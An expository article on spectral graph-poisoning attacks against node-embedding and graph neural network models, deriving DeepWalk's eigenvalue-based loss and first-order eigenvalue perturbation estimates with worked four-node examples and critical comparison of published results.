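# Graph poisoning through spectral attack losses: DeepWalk eigenvalue perturbation, GF-Attack and transfer across models

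## Graphs, node embeddings and attacks on their training data

Graph poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a network's connections before a machine-learning model trains on it. The network might record which papers cite which, or who follows whom. The model might sort the network's members into classes or predict missing connections, and a few false connections can make it noticeably worse at either task. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of fraudsters who fake links to customers with good credit to evade a fraud detector, and spammers who create fake followers to help false news spread.

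Many attackers choose which connections in a graph to change by first training a substitute for the model they want to damage. In a spectral attack, the attacker instead computes a quantity from the graph's eigenvalues, which are numbers that summarise how the network is connected, and looks for changes that increase this quantity. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) presents such an attack against DeepWalk, a popular method for turning nodes into vectors. *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021) describes another, GF-Attack, aimed at a wider family of models. Both use a modest amount of linear algebra, most of which can be shown with a network of four nodes.

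### A graph as a matrix

A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which share an edge. The graphs here are undirected (an edge has no arrow) and unweighted (an edge is either present or absent). Take the path 1-2-3-4, where each node touches only the next one along. Its adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Its degree matrix $D$ holds each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal:

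$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&2&0&0\\0&0&2&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raw adjacency gives well-connected nodes a lot of weight, so most methods rescale it. The normalised adjacency $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ divides the entry for an edge between $i$ and $j$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$. On the path, the edge 1-2 gets the value $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$ and the edge 2-3 gets $1/2$. The related matrix $P=D^{-1}A$ contains the transition probabilities of a random walk. From node 2 the walker goes to node 1 or node 3 with probability one half each, and from node 1 it can only go to node 2.

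The Laplacian is $L=D-A$, and its normalised version is $I-D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Von Luxburg (2007) warns in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* that authors use the name "graph Laplacian" for different matrices, so each paper's definition is worth checking. If $x$ assigns a number to every node, then $x^\top L x$ is the sum, over all edges, of the squared difference between the numbers at the two ends, so it measures disagreement across edges.

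### Eigenvalues as patterns over the nodes

An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The matrix $P$ makes this easy to see, because multiplying by $P$ replaces each node's number with the average over its neighbours. Start with the pattern $(1, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -1)$ on the path. Node 1 has node 2 as its only neighbour, so it receives $\tfrac12$. Node 2 receives the average of $1$ and $-\tfrac12$, which is $\tfrac14$. Every node ends up with half of what it had, so the eigenvalue is $\tfrac12$. The path has four such patterns:

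| Eigenvalue λ of $P$ | Normalised Laplacian eigenvalue, 1 − λ | Pattern over nodes 1 to 4 | Edges where the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | (1, 1/2, −1/2, −1) | 1 |
| −1/2 | 3/2 | (1, −1/2, −1/2, 1) | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 3 |

The first pattern is perfectly smooth and the last flips sign at every step. For this reason, Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, treat Laplacian eigenvalues as frequencies, by analogy with slow and fast sound waves. As *A Spectral Graph Uncertainty Principle* (2012) sets out, each normalised Laplacian eigenvalue is exactly the sum of its pattern's squared differences across edges, divided by the sum of the pattern's squared values weighted by degree. For the second row of the table, the squared differences are $\tfrac14$, $1$ and $\tfrac14$, which sum to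 $1.5$, and the weighted squared values sum to $3$. The ratio is $\tfrac12$, which matches the eigenvalue for that row.

Normalised Laplacian eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2. A connected graph reaches 2 only if its nodes split into two groups with every edge running between them. The path's nodes split this way, into odd and even. A large Laplacian eigenvalue goes with a jagged pattern, whereas a large adjacency eigenvalue goes with a smooth one.

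Multiplying $Pu=\lambda u$ by $D$ gives $Au=\lambda Du$. Each λ that solves this equation for some nonzero $u$ is a generalised eigenvalue of the graph. The normalised adjacency matrix has the same eigenvalues, but entry $i$ of each eigenvector is multiplied by $\sqrt{d_i}$. The set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, which is why these attacks are called spectral.

### Three models that learn from graphs

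A node embedding is a short vector of numbers that represents a node for later use. Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena (2014), in *DeepWalk*, borrowed their way of computing one from language modelling. First, they start a number of short random walks at every node. A walk from node 2 of the path might visit 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. Then they treat each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and run skip-gram, an algorithm that adjusts the vectors until each node's vector is good at predicting the nodes that appear within a few steps of it, on either side. Formally, with $\Phi(v_i)$ the vector of the $i$-th node in a walk and $w$ the window size, skip-gram minimises

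$$-\log \Pr\big(\{v_{i-w},\dots,v_{i-1},v_{i+1},\dots,v_{i+w}\}\mid \Phi(v_i)\big).$$

Nodes that appear near many of the same nodes in the random walks get similar vectors, even if no edge joins them. Computing the probability that one node appears near another is slow in a large graph because it involves every node. The original DeepWalk speeds this up with a binary tree over the nodes, whereas the version that Bojchevski and Günnemann analyse uses negative sampling, which contrasts each real pair of nodes with a few random ones.

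Graph convolutional networks (GCNs), from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, work differently. They take in a feature matrix $X$ as well as the graph, for instance the words that occur in each document, and they learn from labels. Each layer mixes a node's features with those of its neighbours, multiplies by a matrix of learned weights and applies a simple nonlinear function σ:

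$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\big),\qquad H^{(0)}=X.$$

Here $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with an edge added from every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own features, and $\tilde D$ is the degree matrix of $\tilde A$. In the first layer, node 1 of the path gets $\tfrac12$ of its own features plus $1/\sqrt6\approx0.41$ of node 2's. The usual GCN has two layers, so information travels up to two edges.

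How much of this machinery matters? Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the nonlinear functions between layers and merged the weights into one matrix Θ. The result is Simple Graph Convolution, or SGC:

$$\hat Y=\mathrm{softmax}(S^K X\Theta),\qquad S=\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2},$$

where softmax turns scores into class probabilities and $K$ is the number of mixing steps. The factor $S^K$ contains nothing learned. It is a graph filter, a fixed matrix function of the graph that blends each node's features with those of nodes nearby, and training reduces to ordinary logistic regression on the blended features. On the four-node path, two mixing steps multiply the four patterns (slightly altered by the self-connections) by about 1, 0.53, 0.03 and 0.05. The smooth ones survive and the jagged ones nearly vanish, which is why Wu and colleagues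 call SGC a low-pass filter. It matched the accuracy of GCN on many tasks. That is a useful fact for an attacker, since it suggests that much of what a GCN does with a graph goes through a matrix anyone can compute from the edges.

### What the models are for, and the graphs researchers test them on

In node classification, the classes of some nodes are known, and the model predicts the classes of the others. In a citation graph, for example, a paper's class might be its field. In link prediction, the model predicts which pairs of nodes are likely to share an edge, often by using the dot product of their embeddings as a score.

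DeepWalk learns node vectors without using labels, whereas a GCN trains on the labels directly. Perozzi and colleagues wanted the vectors to depend only on the graph's structure, so that several tasks could share them and a poor choice of labelled nodes could not degrade them. A simple classifier then learns from the vectors and whatever labels exist. An attacker therefore has no single task's training signal to target, but a successful attack on the vectors may hurt every task that uses them.

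Four graphs recur in the experiments. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, list the sizes of the versions they use:

| Graph | Nodes and edges | Node count | Edge count | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (Cora-ML version) | papers and citations | 2,810 | 7,981 | 7 |
| Citeseer | papers and citations | 2,110 | 3,757 | 6 |
| PubMed | papers and citations | 19,717 | 44,324 | 3 |
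| PolBlogs | political blogs and the links between them | 1,222 | 16,714 | 2 |

PolBlogs has no node features and is much denser than the others. A blog has about 27 neighbours on average, while a Citeseer paper has fewer than four. Different papers also use different versions of a dataset under the same name. Kipf and Welling's Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, and their Citeseer has 3,327 nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann give 15,962 edges for Cora, which is 7,981 edges with each counted once in each direction. None of these graphs is large by commercial standards.

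### Edge flips, budgets, poisoning and evasion

An edge flip adds an edge that is absent or removes one that is present. It changes the matrix entries $A_{ij}$ and $A_{ji}$ from 0 to 1 or back, and the degrees of both nodes by one. The budget is the number of flips the attacker may make. Researchers usually state it as a share of the existing edges, so a 5% budget on Cora-ML is 399 flips. Limiting the number of flips is a crude way to model an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, and some studies add further limits. Zügner and Günnemann, for example, also forbid flips that leave a node with no neighbours or visibly distort the degree distribution. The attacker may aim to lower performance across the whole graph or to make a model's prediction wrong for one particular node.

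The victim model is the model whose performance the attacker wants to damage. A poisoning attack alters the graph before the victim trains on it, while an evasion attack alters it afterwards, when the victim's parameters are fixed. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, between attacks at the training stage and attacks on a deployed model. The two stages involve different data for images or emails, but often the same graph for node classification, so the practical difference there is whether the victim's parameters adjust to the attacker's changes.

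Training on a poisoned graph can change a network's weights in a harmful direction. Zügner and Günnemann altered a quarter of the edges of Cora-ML with a poisoning attack, then tested weights learned from the clean and altered graphs on both graphs. Weights from the clean graph gave an accuracy of 0.85 on the clean graph and 0.83 on the altered one. With weights from the altered graph, accuracy fell to around 0.5 or lower, even on the clean graph. Because the edge changes were chosen for poisoning, this does not show that evasion is weak in general, but it does show that an attack that succeeds in one setting may not succeed in the other. This is relevant to GF-Attack because Chang and colleagues derive their loss for evasion, with the parameters held constant, and then test it in both settings.

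### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

Write $A'$ for the altered adjacency matrix, θ for whatever the victim learns and $f$ for the budget. The attacker wants to solve

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal L_{\text{attack}}(A',\theta^*)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(A',\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad \|A'-A\|_0=2f.$$

The last condition counts changed entries of the matrix, two for every flip, and $A'$ must stay symmetric. The inner problem is the victim's training, which the attacker has to anticipate when solving the outer problem of choosing $A'$. For evasion, the inner problem uses the clean $A$, so θ* is a constant and the two problems can be solved separately.

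In an attack on DeepWalk, θ is the table of embeddings, and the training loss and attack loss can be the same function. The attacker looks for a graph on which even the best embedding has a high loss. Attacking a classifier is harder to formulate because the attacker wants to raise the error on nodes whose labels are hidden. The attacker can't compute that error, so must use a substitute, such as the error on the labelled nodes.

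The two-level problem is hard for several compounding reasons. A graph of $N$ nodes has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs to flip, about 3.9 million for Cora-ML. Scoring each flip exactly means retraining the victim model on the altered graph, so at one second per training run, choosing the first flip would take about 46 days. Flips also interact, so the best set of 399 need not consist of the 399 best single flips. The number of possible sets has more than 1,700 digits.

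Gradient methods, the standard way to avoid such searches, are poorly suited to this problem. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an entry of $A$, but the attacker can only change that entry by a whole unit. Gradient methods that consider every pair of nodes also need the full $N\times N$ table in memory, which becomes impossible for large graphs. In addition, DeepWalk trains on sampled walks, and sampling is not differentiable, so derivatives of the loss cannot be traced back to the edges.

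One response is to train a surrogate model and attack that instead. The spectral attacks try to remove the inner problem by finding a formula for the damage that depends only on the graph, or on the graph and its features. Eigenvalues are a natural basis for such a formula because changing them affects any model that repeatedly averages over neighbours, whatever labels it is later given. For example, adding the edge 1-4 to the four-node path closes it into a ring and moves the generalised eigenvalues from $1, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -1$ to $1, 0, 0, -1$.

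A shift in the graph's spectrum may not make the victim model less accurate. A loss defined on the spectrum is different from classification error, and a victim that retrains may find other weights that compensate for the shift. A GCN also uses node features, which edge flips leave unchanged. It therefore takes experiments as well as mathematics to determine whether a loss computed from the graph alone, with no trained substitute for the victim, can pick edge flips that harm many different models.

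## DeepWalk's training loss written in terms of eigenvalues

To score an edge flip without retraining DeepWalk, an attacker needs a formula for the loss DeepWalk would reach on any graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann derive one in five steps. They replace DeepWalk's training with a matrix factorisation, compute the loss from the matrix's singular values, drop a logarithm from the matrix, rewrite the resulting matrix in terms of the graph's generalised eigenvalues, and bound its singular values. The rewriting is exact, as is the loss calculation if one accepts the factorisation, while the final step gives an inequality. Treating DeepWalk as a plain factorisation and dropping the logarithm are assumptions, supported mostly by experiments.

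### The matrix behind DeepWalk

Suppose the random walks have produced $N$ pairs of nodes that appear within $T$ steps of each other. The pair $(i,j)$ occurs $n_{ij}$ times, and node $i$ occurs in $n_i$ pairs. DeepWalk with negative sampling learns two vectors per node, one for its role as the centre of a window and one for its role as a neighbour. Let $x$ be the dot product of $i$'s centre vector and $j$'s neighbour vector. The pair then adds

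$$n_{ij}\log g(x)+b\,\frac{n_i n_j}{N}\log g(-x),\qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

to the quantity that training maximises, where $b$ is the number of random pairs drawn for each real one. The first term pushes $x$ up for nodes that occur together, and the second pushes it down for nodes that are merely common. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, studied the same objective for words. Setting the derivative to zero, they found that the best value is

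$$x=\log\frac{n_{ij}\,N}{n_i n_j}-\log b .$$

The fraction is how often the pair occurs divided by how often it would occur by chance, and its logarithm is the pair's pointwise mutual information. So training fits vectors whose dot products reproduce a table of these values.

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, worked out what that table is for a graph. They assume that the graph is undirected, connected and not bipartite, meaning that its nodes do not split into two groups with every edge running between them. As the walks grow infinitely long, the table converges to the elementwise logarithm of

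$$M=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\,S,\qquad S=\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\Big)D^{-1},\qquad P=D^{-1}A,$$

where $\mathrm{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all degrees. With $b=1$, each entry of $M$ is a ratio of two probabilities. On the four-node path with $T=2$, a walker from node 1 is certain to be at node 2 after one step and certain not to be there after two, an average of $\tfrac12$. A walker at a random point of a long walk is at node 2 with probability $2/6$. The ratio is 1.5, so $M_{12}=1.5$. (The path is bipartite, so it can illustrate the algebra but doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.)

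A random walk can't get from node 1 to node 4 in two steps, so $M_{14}=0$ and its logarithm is minus infinity. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by raising every entry below 1 to 1 before taking the logarithm, and Bojchevski and Günnemann use the same matrix, $\hat M=\log(\max(M,1))$. This clipping is a practical fix that isn't part of the limit theorem. Its effect seems small, since Levy and Goldberg found that on English Wikipedia the clipped table brought the training objective within 0.0001% of its best possible value.

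When they take the derivative, Levy and Goldberg assume that every dot product can vary freely, which requires about as many dimensions as there are words, or here nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann use only 64 dimensions for the 2,810 nodes of Cora, so some dot products have to miss their targets. Skip-gram penalises a miss on a frequent pair more than one on a rare pair, while a plain factorisation penalises both equally. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) also states that negative sampling for word embeddings attains its target matrix only where the limit on rank does not bind. With 100 dimensions and five negative samples, Levy and Goldberg's plain factorisation missed the best objective value by 95.8%, compared with 39.3% for skip-gram.

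Bojchevski and Günnemann call DeepWalk "equivalent" to factorising $\hat M$, but that word is too strong for the embeddings people actually train. The factorisation may still be good enough for choosing which edges to attack. When they removed 250 edges of Cora chosen with their loss, node-classification scores fell by 3.59% for embeddings from the factorisation and 3.97% for those from skip-gram.

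### The part that K dimensions leave out

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each of rank one, with a non-negative weight called a singular value. For a symmetric matrix such as $\hat M$, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. Keeping the $K$ patterns with the largest weights gives the closest possible matrix of rank $K$, where closeness means the sum of squared errors over all entries. The error that remains is the root of the summed squares of the weights left out:

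$$\mathcal L_{DW1}(A)=\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\sigma_p(\hat M)^2\Big]^{1/2}.$$

This standard theorem is exact. If DeepWalk factorises $\hat M$ in this way, DW1 is the loss of its best $K$-dimensional embedding, and an attacker can compute that loss without computing the embedding. DW1 does not contain θ*, so the attacker no longer has to solve the inner problem of the two-level formulation.

The singular values left out form the spectral tail, which contains 2,746 values for Cora with $K=64$. Recomputing them for each of millions of possible flips would still be far too slow. The paper's loss DW2 keeps the logarithm and estimates how the singular values of $\hat M$ change after a flip. DW3, the loss behind the main attack, does without $\hat M$.

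### From DeepWalk's matrix to the graph's eigenvalues

The elementwise logarithm is the obstacle. Raising a matrix to a power raises its eigenvalues to that power, but taking the logarithm of each entry has no such simple effect on them. Qiu and colleagues had already written that "good tools are currently not available" to analyse this operation. Bojchevski and Günnemann leave out both the logarithm and the clipping, and work with $M$, a constant multiple of $S$.

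For $S$ there is an exact formula. Put the generalised eigenvalues of the graph on the diagonal of Λ and the matching eigenvectors in the columns of $U$, scaled so that $U^\top D U=I$. Then

$$S=U\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}\Lambda^r\Big)U^\top .$$

This holds for any undirected graph in which every node has a neighbour. It looks like an ordinary eigenvalue decomposition, but the columns of $U$ are perpendicular only after weighting by degree, so the sums $\sum_r\lambda^r$ are generally not the eigenvalues of $S$. They only limit how large its singular values can be. Qiu and colleagues showed that, with the absolute values of the sums sorted from largest to smallest,

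$$\sigma_p(S)\le\frac{1}{d_{\min}}\Big|\sum_{r=1}^{T}\lambda_{\pi(p)}^r\Big|,$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree and π does the sorting. The argument treats $S$ as the symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $\sum_r\lambda^r$, multiplied on each side by $D^{-1/2}$. Neither multiplication can enlarge a singular value by more than $1/\sqrt{d_{\min}}$.

On the path, the eigenvalues are $1,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-1$ and the smallest degree is 1. With $T=2$, the sums λ + λ² are 2, 0.75, −0.25 and 0. The table compares the resulting bounds with the true singular values of $S$ and with those of the matrix that DeepWalk is supposed to factorise.

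| Position p | Bound on the singular value of $S$ | Singular value of $S$ | Singular value of $\hat M$ with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

For $K=2$, the tail of the bounds is $\sqrt{0.25^2+0^2}=0.25$, against a true tail of 0.19 for $S$. Putting the constants back gives

$$\mathcal L_{DW3}(A')=\frac{\mathrm{vol}(A')}{T\,b}\Big[\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\tilde\sigma_p^2\Big]^{1/2},$$

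in which $\tilde\sigma_p$ is the bound for the altered graph, computed from estimated eigenvalues. For the unaltered path, the constant is $6/2=3$, so DW3 is 0.75.

The bound is exact when all nodes have the same degree and gets looser as degrees vary more. The reverse argument gives a lower bound of $|\sum_r\lambda^r|/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest degree, so the upper bound can overstate a singular value by at most a factor of $d_{\max}/d_{\min}$, which is large in a network with hubs. Bojchevski and Günnemann plotted bounds and true values for Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs and found that the gap varied between graphs but was relatively small overall. The gap matters because the attacker maximises the upper bound, and a flip that raises the bound need not raise the true value.

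The two factors in front of the eigenvalue sums also affect the score. Adding an edge raises the volume by 2 and removing one lowers it by 2. On Cora this changes the loss by about 0.013%. The change is the same for every addition and for every removal, so it can't alter the ranking within either group, but it gives additions a slight advantage over removals. Bojchevski and Günnemann mostly avoid the issue by choosing additions and removals from separate lists.

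The smallest degree is a cruder factor because it changes in whole steps. If every node has at least two neighbours, removing one edge from a node with exactly two doubles the factor $1/d_{\min}$ in every bound, whatever happens to the eigenvalues. Closing the path into a ring halves that factor, because the smallest degree rises from 1 to 2. Such changes are rare in a sparse network. If at least three nodes have only one neighbour, adding a single edge leaves the smallest degree at 1. Removals can't lower it further, because the attack sets aside one random edge per node so that no node becomes isolated.

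### What the missing logarithm does

The last two columns of the path's table differ greatly. $S$ has one dominant pattern and one that vanishes. The clipping and logarithm remove every link from nodes 1 and 2 to nodes 3 and 4, which leaves two identical blocks and therefore two equal pairs of singular values. For $K=2$, DW1 is 0.24 and DW3 is 0.75.

DW3 can be smaller than DW1. For $K=3$ on the same path, DW3 is 0 and DW1 is 0.17. Bojchevski and Günnemann describe DW3 as an upper bound on DW1 "excluding the elementwise logarithm", and the path shows that the bound can fail when the logarithm is included. Qiu and colleagues show that the clipped logarithms of two matrices are at least as close as the matrices themselves. But the logarithm of a rank-$K$ matrix usually has a higher rank, so this result does not bound the error of a rank-$K$ embedding.

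In DW3, the number of negative samples $b$ scales every score by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which flips are chosen. It does affect $\hat M$, where clipping leaves a positive entry only for pairs that occur together more than $b$ times as often as expected by chance.

Evidence suggests that the logarithm matters to the embeddings themselves. *InfiniteWalk* (Chanpuriya and Musco, 2020) lets the window size $T$ go to infinity, where DeepWalk's matrix, suitably rescaled, becomes almost the pseudoinverse of the graph Laplacian. Embeddings made directly from this limit classified nodes poorly on all three networks tested (blogger friendships, protein interactions and word co-occurrences). Applying $\log(1+x/T)$ to each entry before embedding, with a floor to keep the argument positive, made the results competitive with DeepWalk's. Even thresholding each entry to 0 or 1 recovered most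 of the gain on two of the networks. According to Chanpuriya and Musco, $T$ largely controls the strength of the logarithm's nonlinearity, which weakens as $T$ grows. The nonlinearity should therefore be far from negligible at the window size of 5 that Bojchevski and Günnemann use.

By contrast, Bojchevski and Günnemann saw no significant change in performance on later tasks when they built embeddings from $U$ and $\sum_r\Lambda^r$ without the logarithm for attacks on single nodes. The two findings come from different graphs, windows and matrices, so they don't strictly conflict. Chanpuriya and Musco's networks have 39 to 50 labels each, while the graphs that Bojchevski and Günnemann attack have two to seven classes, and a loss of embedding quality may be visible only on the harder task.

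An attacker can use a formula that makes poor embeddings if it ranks the flips correctly, and the evidence for the ranking is better. Bojchevski and Günnemann sampled 20,000 candidate flips on Cora and computed both DW3 and the actual loss with the logarithm. With $K=32$ the correlation was 0.90, and they report that the result also holds for 64 and 128 dimensions. The correlation for DW2, which keeps the logarithm, was only 0.11, so the error in estimating a flip's effect can matter more than omitting the logarithm. However, the attack needs agreement on the few hundred highest-ranked flips, which a correlation over random candidates doesn't establish.

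Mathematicians have since made progress on elementwise functions. *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (2023) describes the leading singular values after such a function is applied to a weak low-rank signal plus random noise. *Entrywise application of non-linear functions on orthogonally invariant matrices* (Speicher and Wendel, 2024) treats another family of large random matrices. Neither result covers the matrix of one particular graph with one edge changed.

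### Whether a higher loss means worse embeddings

Even if all five steps were exact, a higher loss would not always mean a worse embedding, as the path shows. Suppose nodes 1 and 2 belong to one class and nodes 3 and 4 to the other. With $T=2$, $b=1$ and $K=2$, factorising $\hat M$ puts the first two nodes along one direction and the last two along another, so a classifier can separate the classes perfectly. Adding the edge 1-4 turns the path into a ring, where a walker's two steps reach every node with the same average probability and every entry of $M$ equals 1. All four nodes then get the same vector, and no classifier can tell them apart. Yet DW1 falls from 0.24 to 0 and DW3 from 0.75 to 0, so an attacker maximising either loss would reject this flip.

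A four-node ring with a window that spans it is an extreme case, but the same reasoning applies to larger graphs. The loss measures how much of the altered graph's matrix the embedding fails to reproduce, without comparing the embedding with the clean graph or any labels. An embedding that perfectly reproduces a misleading graph's matrix therefore has zero loss. The tail also omits exactly the $K$ patterns that the embedding keeps, which are the ones a classifier will use.

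In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann compared their attacks with simple rules, including random flips and a degree rule that removes the edges whose endpoints have the most neighbours in total. The degree rule raised the loss more than any other simple rule, but it was not the most harmful of them for node classification. The flips chosen with DW3 raised the loss and harmed classification more than any of the simple rules. On Cora they reduced classification performance by up to about 5% more than the strongest simple rule, and on PolBlogs, adding 6% of edges reduced performance by more than 23%. Maximising DW3 therefore does find harmful edges, but an attack that raises the loss more than another doesn't always do more damage. Bojchevski and Günnemann treat classification as only a proxy for embedding quality.

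A broader comparison of simple rules gives a possible reason for the mismatch. Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, altered 20% of edges and retrained ten embedding methods, including DeepWalk. Deleting edges by degree did the most harm when the task was to recover the original graph's edges from the embeddings, but when the task was to classify the nodes of Citeseer, the most harmful deletions were of edges between a high-degree and a low-degree node. DeepWalk's loss measures reconstruction, so a rule that hurts reconstruction may well score highly on it without being the best way to reduce classification accuracy. However, the two tasks used different networks, and Mara and colleagues found no significant differences between the simple rules overall and did not test DW3.

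Levy and Goldberg had also found that, for word embeddings, a better objective value did not always mean better task performance. With 15 negative samples and 100 dimensions, plain factorisation missed the best objective value by 266% and skip-gram by only 7.8%, yet the factorised vectors could match or beat skip-gram's on word similarity tasks. Skip-gram did better on analogy questions.

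## Estimating what one edge flip does to the eigenvalues

An attacker who knows the altered graph's generalised eigenvalues can compute DW3 quickly. But finding those eigenvalues exactly takes a full decomposition for each flip, and Cora has about 3.9 million possible flips. Bojchevski and Günnemann decompose only the clean graph and use the result to estimate how far each flip would move every eigenvalue. The estimate is the first term of a power series, so it is reliable when a flip changes the graph only slightly but can be badly wrong for larger changes.

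### Deriving the formula

Let $\Delta w$ be $+1$ if the attacker adds the edge $(i,j)$ and $-1$ if they remove it. The flip changes the adjacency matrix by $\Delta A$, which has $\Delta w$ in positions $(i,j)$ and $(j,i)$, and the degree matrix by $\Delta D$, which has $\Delta w$ in positions $(i,i)$ and $(j,j)$. Everything else in both matrices is zero. An eigenvalue λ with eigenvector $u$ moves to $\lambda+\Delta\lambda$ and $u+\Delta u$, which must satisfy

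$$(A+\Delta A)(u+\Delta u)=(\lambda+\Delta\lambda)(D+\Delta D)(u+\Delta u).$$

Subtract the original equation $Au=\lambda Du$ and drop every product of two or more changes, on the assumption that such products are tiny. This leaves

$$A\,\Delta u+\Delta A\,u=\lambda D\,\Delta u+\lambda\,\Delta D\,u+\Delta\lambda\,Du.$$

Now multiply from the left by $u^\top$. Because $A$ and $D$ are symmetric, $u^\top A=\lambda u^\top D$, so the two terms containing $\Delta u$ cancel. With eigenvectors scaled so that $u^\top Du=1$, the result is

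$$\Delta\lambda\approx u^\top(\Delta A-\lambda\Delta D)u=\Delta w\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big).$$

The first part comes from the added or removed edge. Adding an edge raises the eigenvalue if the pattern has the same sign at both nodes, and lowers it if the signs differ. The second part comes from the change in degrees. Each extra neighbour reduces the weight of the existing ones, which pulls the eigenvalue towards zero. The formula uses only λ and two entries of $u$, so each eigenvalue takes a small, fixed amount of computation.

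The constant pattern provides a quick check of the formula. Its eigenvalue is 1 in every graph, so an edge flip should not change it, and the formula correctly gives a change of $2c^2-2c^2=0$. The conference poster by Bojchevski and Günnemann has $+\lambda\Delta D$ instead of $-\lambda\Delta D$, which fails this check and must be a misprint.

### Why the generalised problem helps

In the generalised problem, a flip adds 1 to, or subtracts 1 from, two entries of $A$ and two entries of $D$. The normalised adjacency matrix has the same eigenvalues, but in that matrix a flip also rescales every other edge at $i$ and $j$. For example, closing the four-node path into a ring with the edge 1-4 changes the entry for the edge 1-2 from 0.71 to 0.5. If a node has 1,000 neighbours, adding one edge changes the entries for all 1,000 existing edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann call this change multiplicative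 and argue that it makes efficient approximation harder.

That is too pessimistic. *FoSR* (2022), a method that adds edges to help information travel through a graph neural network, estimates the change in the second eigenvalue of the normalised matrix directly. The eigenvector equation collapses the sum over all those neighbours. For an added edge and a unit-length eigenvector $x=D^{1/2}u$, this leaves

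$$\Delta\lambda\approx\frac{2x_ix_j}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}-2\lambda\sum_{k\in\{i,j\}}x_k^2\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{d_k}{d_k+1}}\right),$$

which also takes constant time. The generalised version has the simpler derivation and formula, but it isn't always the more accurate one.

### Closing the path into a ring

On the path 1-2-3-4, the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\tfrac12$ is $(1,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-1)$, divided by $\sqrt3$ so that $u^\top Du=1$. For the new edge 1-4, $u_1u_4=-\tfrac13$ and $u_1^2+u_4^2=\tfrac23$, so the estimated change is $-\tfrac23-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23=-1$. This estimate puts the new eigenvalue at $-0.5$, but it actually falls from $0.5$ to 0.

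| Clean eigenvalue | Estimate from the generalised problem | Estimate from the normalised matrix | True value in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.03 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.97 | −1 |

The generalised estimate is exact for the eigenvalues 1 and −1 and swaps the two middle ones, so the estimated spectrum is the same set as the clean one. With $T=2$, $b=1$ and $K=2$, the estimated DW3 falls from 0.75 to 0.5 only because the volume and the smallest degree have changed. With the true eigenvalues, DW3 is 0.

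Suppose the edge 1-4 appears gradually, with a weight $w$ that grows from 0 to 1. The eigenvalue that starts at $\tfrac12$ then has the exact value

$$\lambda(w)=\frac{1-w}{2(1+w)}.$$

Its slope is $-1$ at the start and $-\tfrac14$ at the end, because extra weight has less effect on a node that already has more weight. The first-order formula uses the initial slope over the whole interval. Adding more terms of the series wouldn't correct the estimate, because a whole edge is too large a change for an end node with one neighbour. At $w=1$, the partial sums keep alternating between $0.5$ and $-0.5$.

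### Removing an edge from a complete graph

The formula does better when nodes have more neighbours. Take a complete graph of 11 nodes, in which every node has all ten others as neighbours, and the pattern $e_i-e_j$, which is 1 at node $i$, −1 at node $j$ and 0 elsewhere. The average over the neighbours of $i$ is $-\tfrac1{10}$, so the eigenvalue is −0.1. After scaling, $u_i^2=u_j^2=\tfrac1{20}$. Removing the edge $(i,j)$ gives

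$$\Delta\lambda\approx-\big(-0.1+0.1\times0.1\big)=0.09,$$

and an estimated eigenvalue of −0.01. The true value is 0, because every remaining neighbour of $i$ and $j$ has the value 0.

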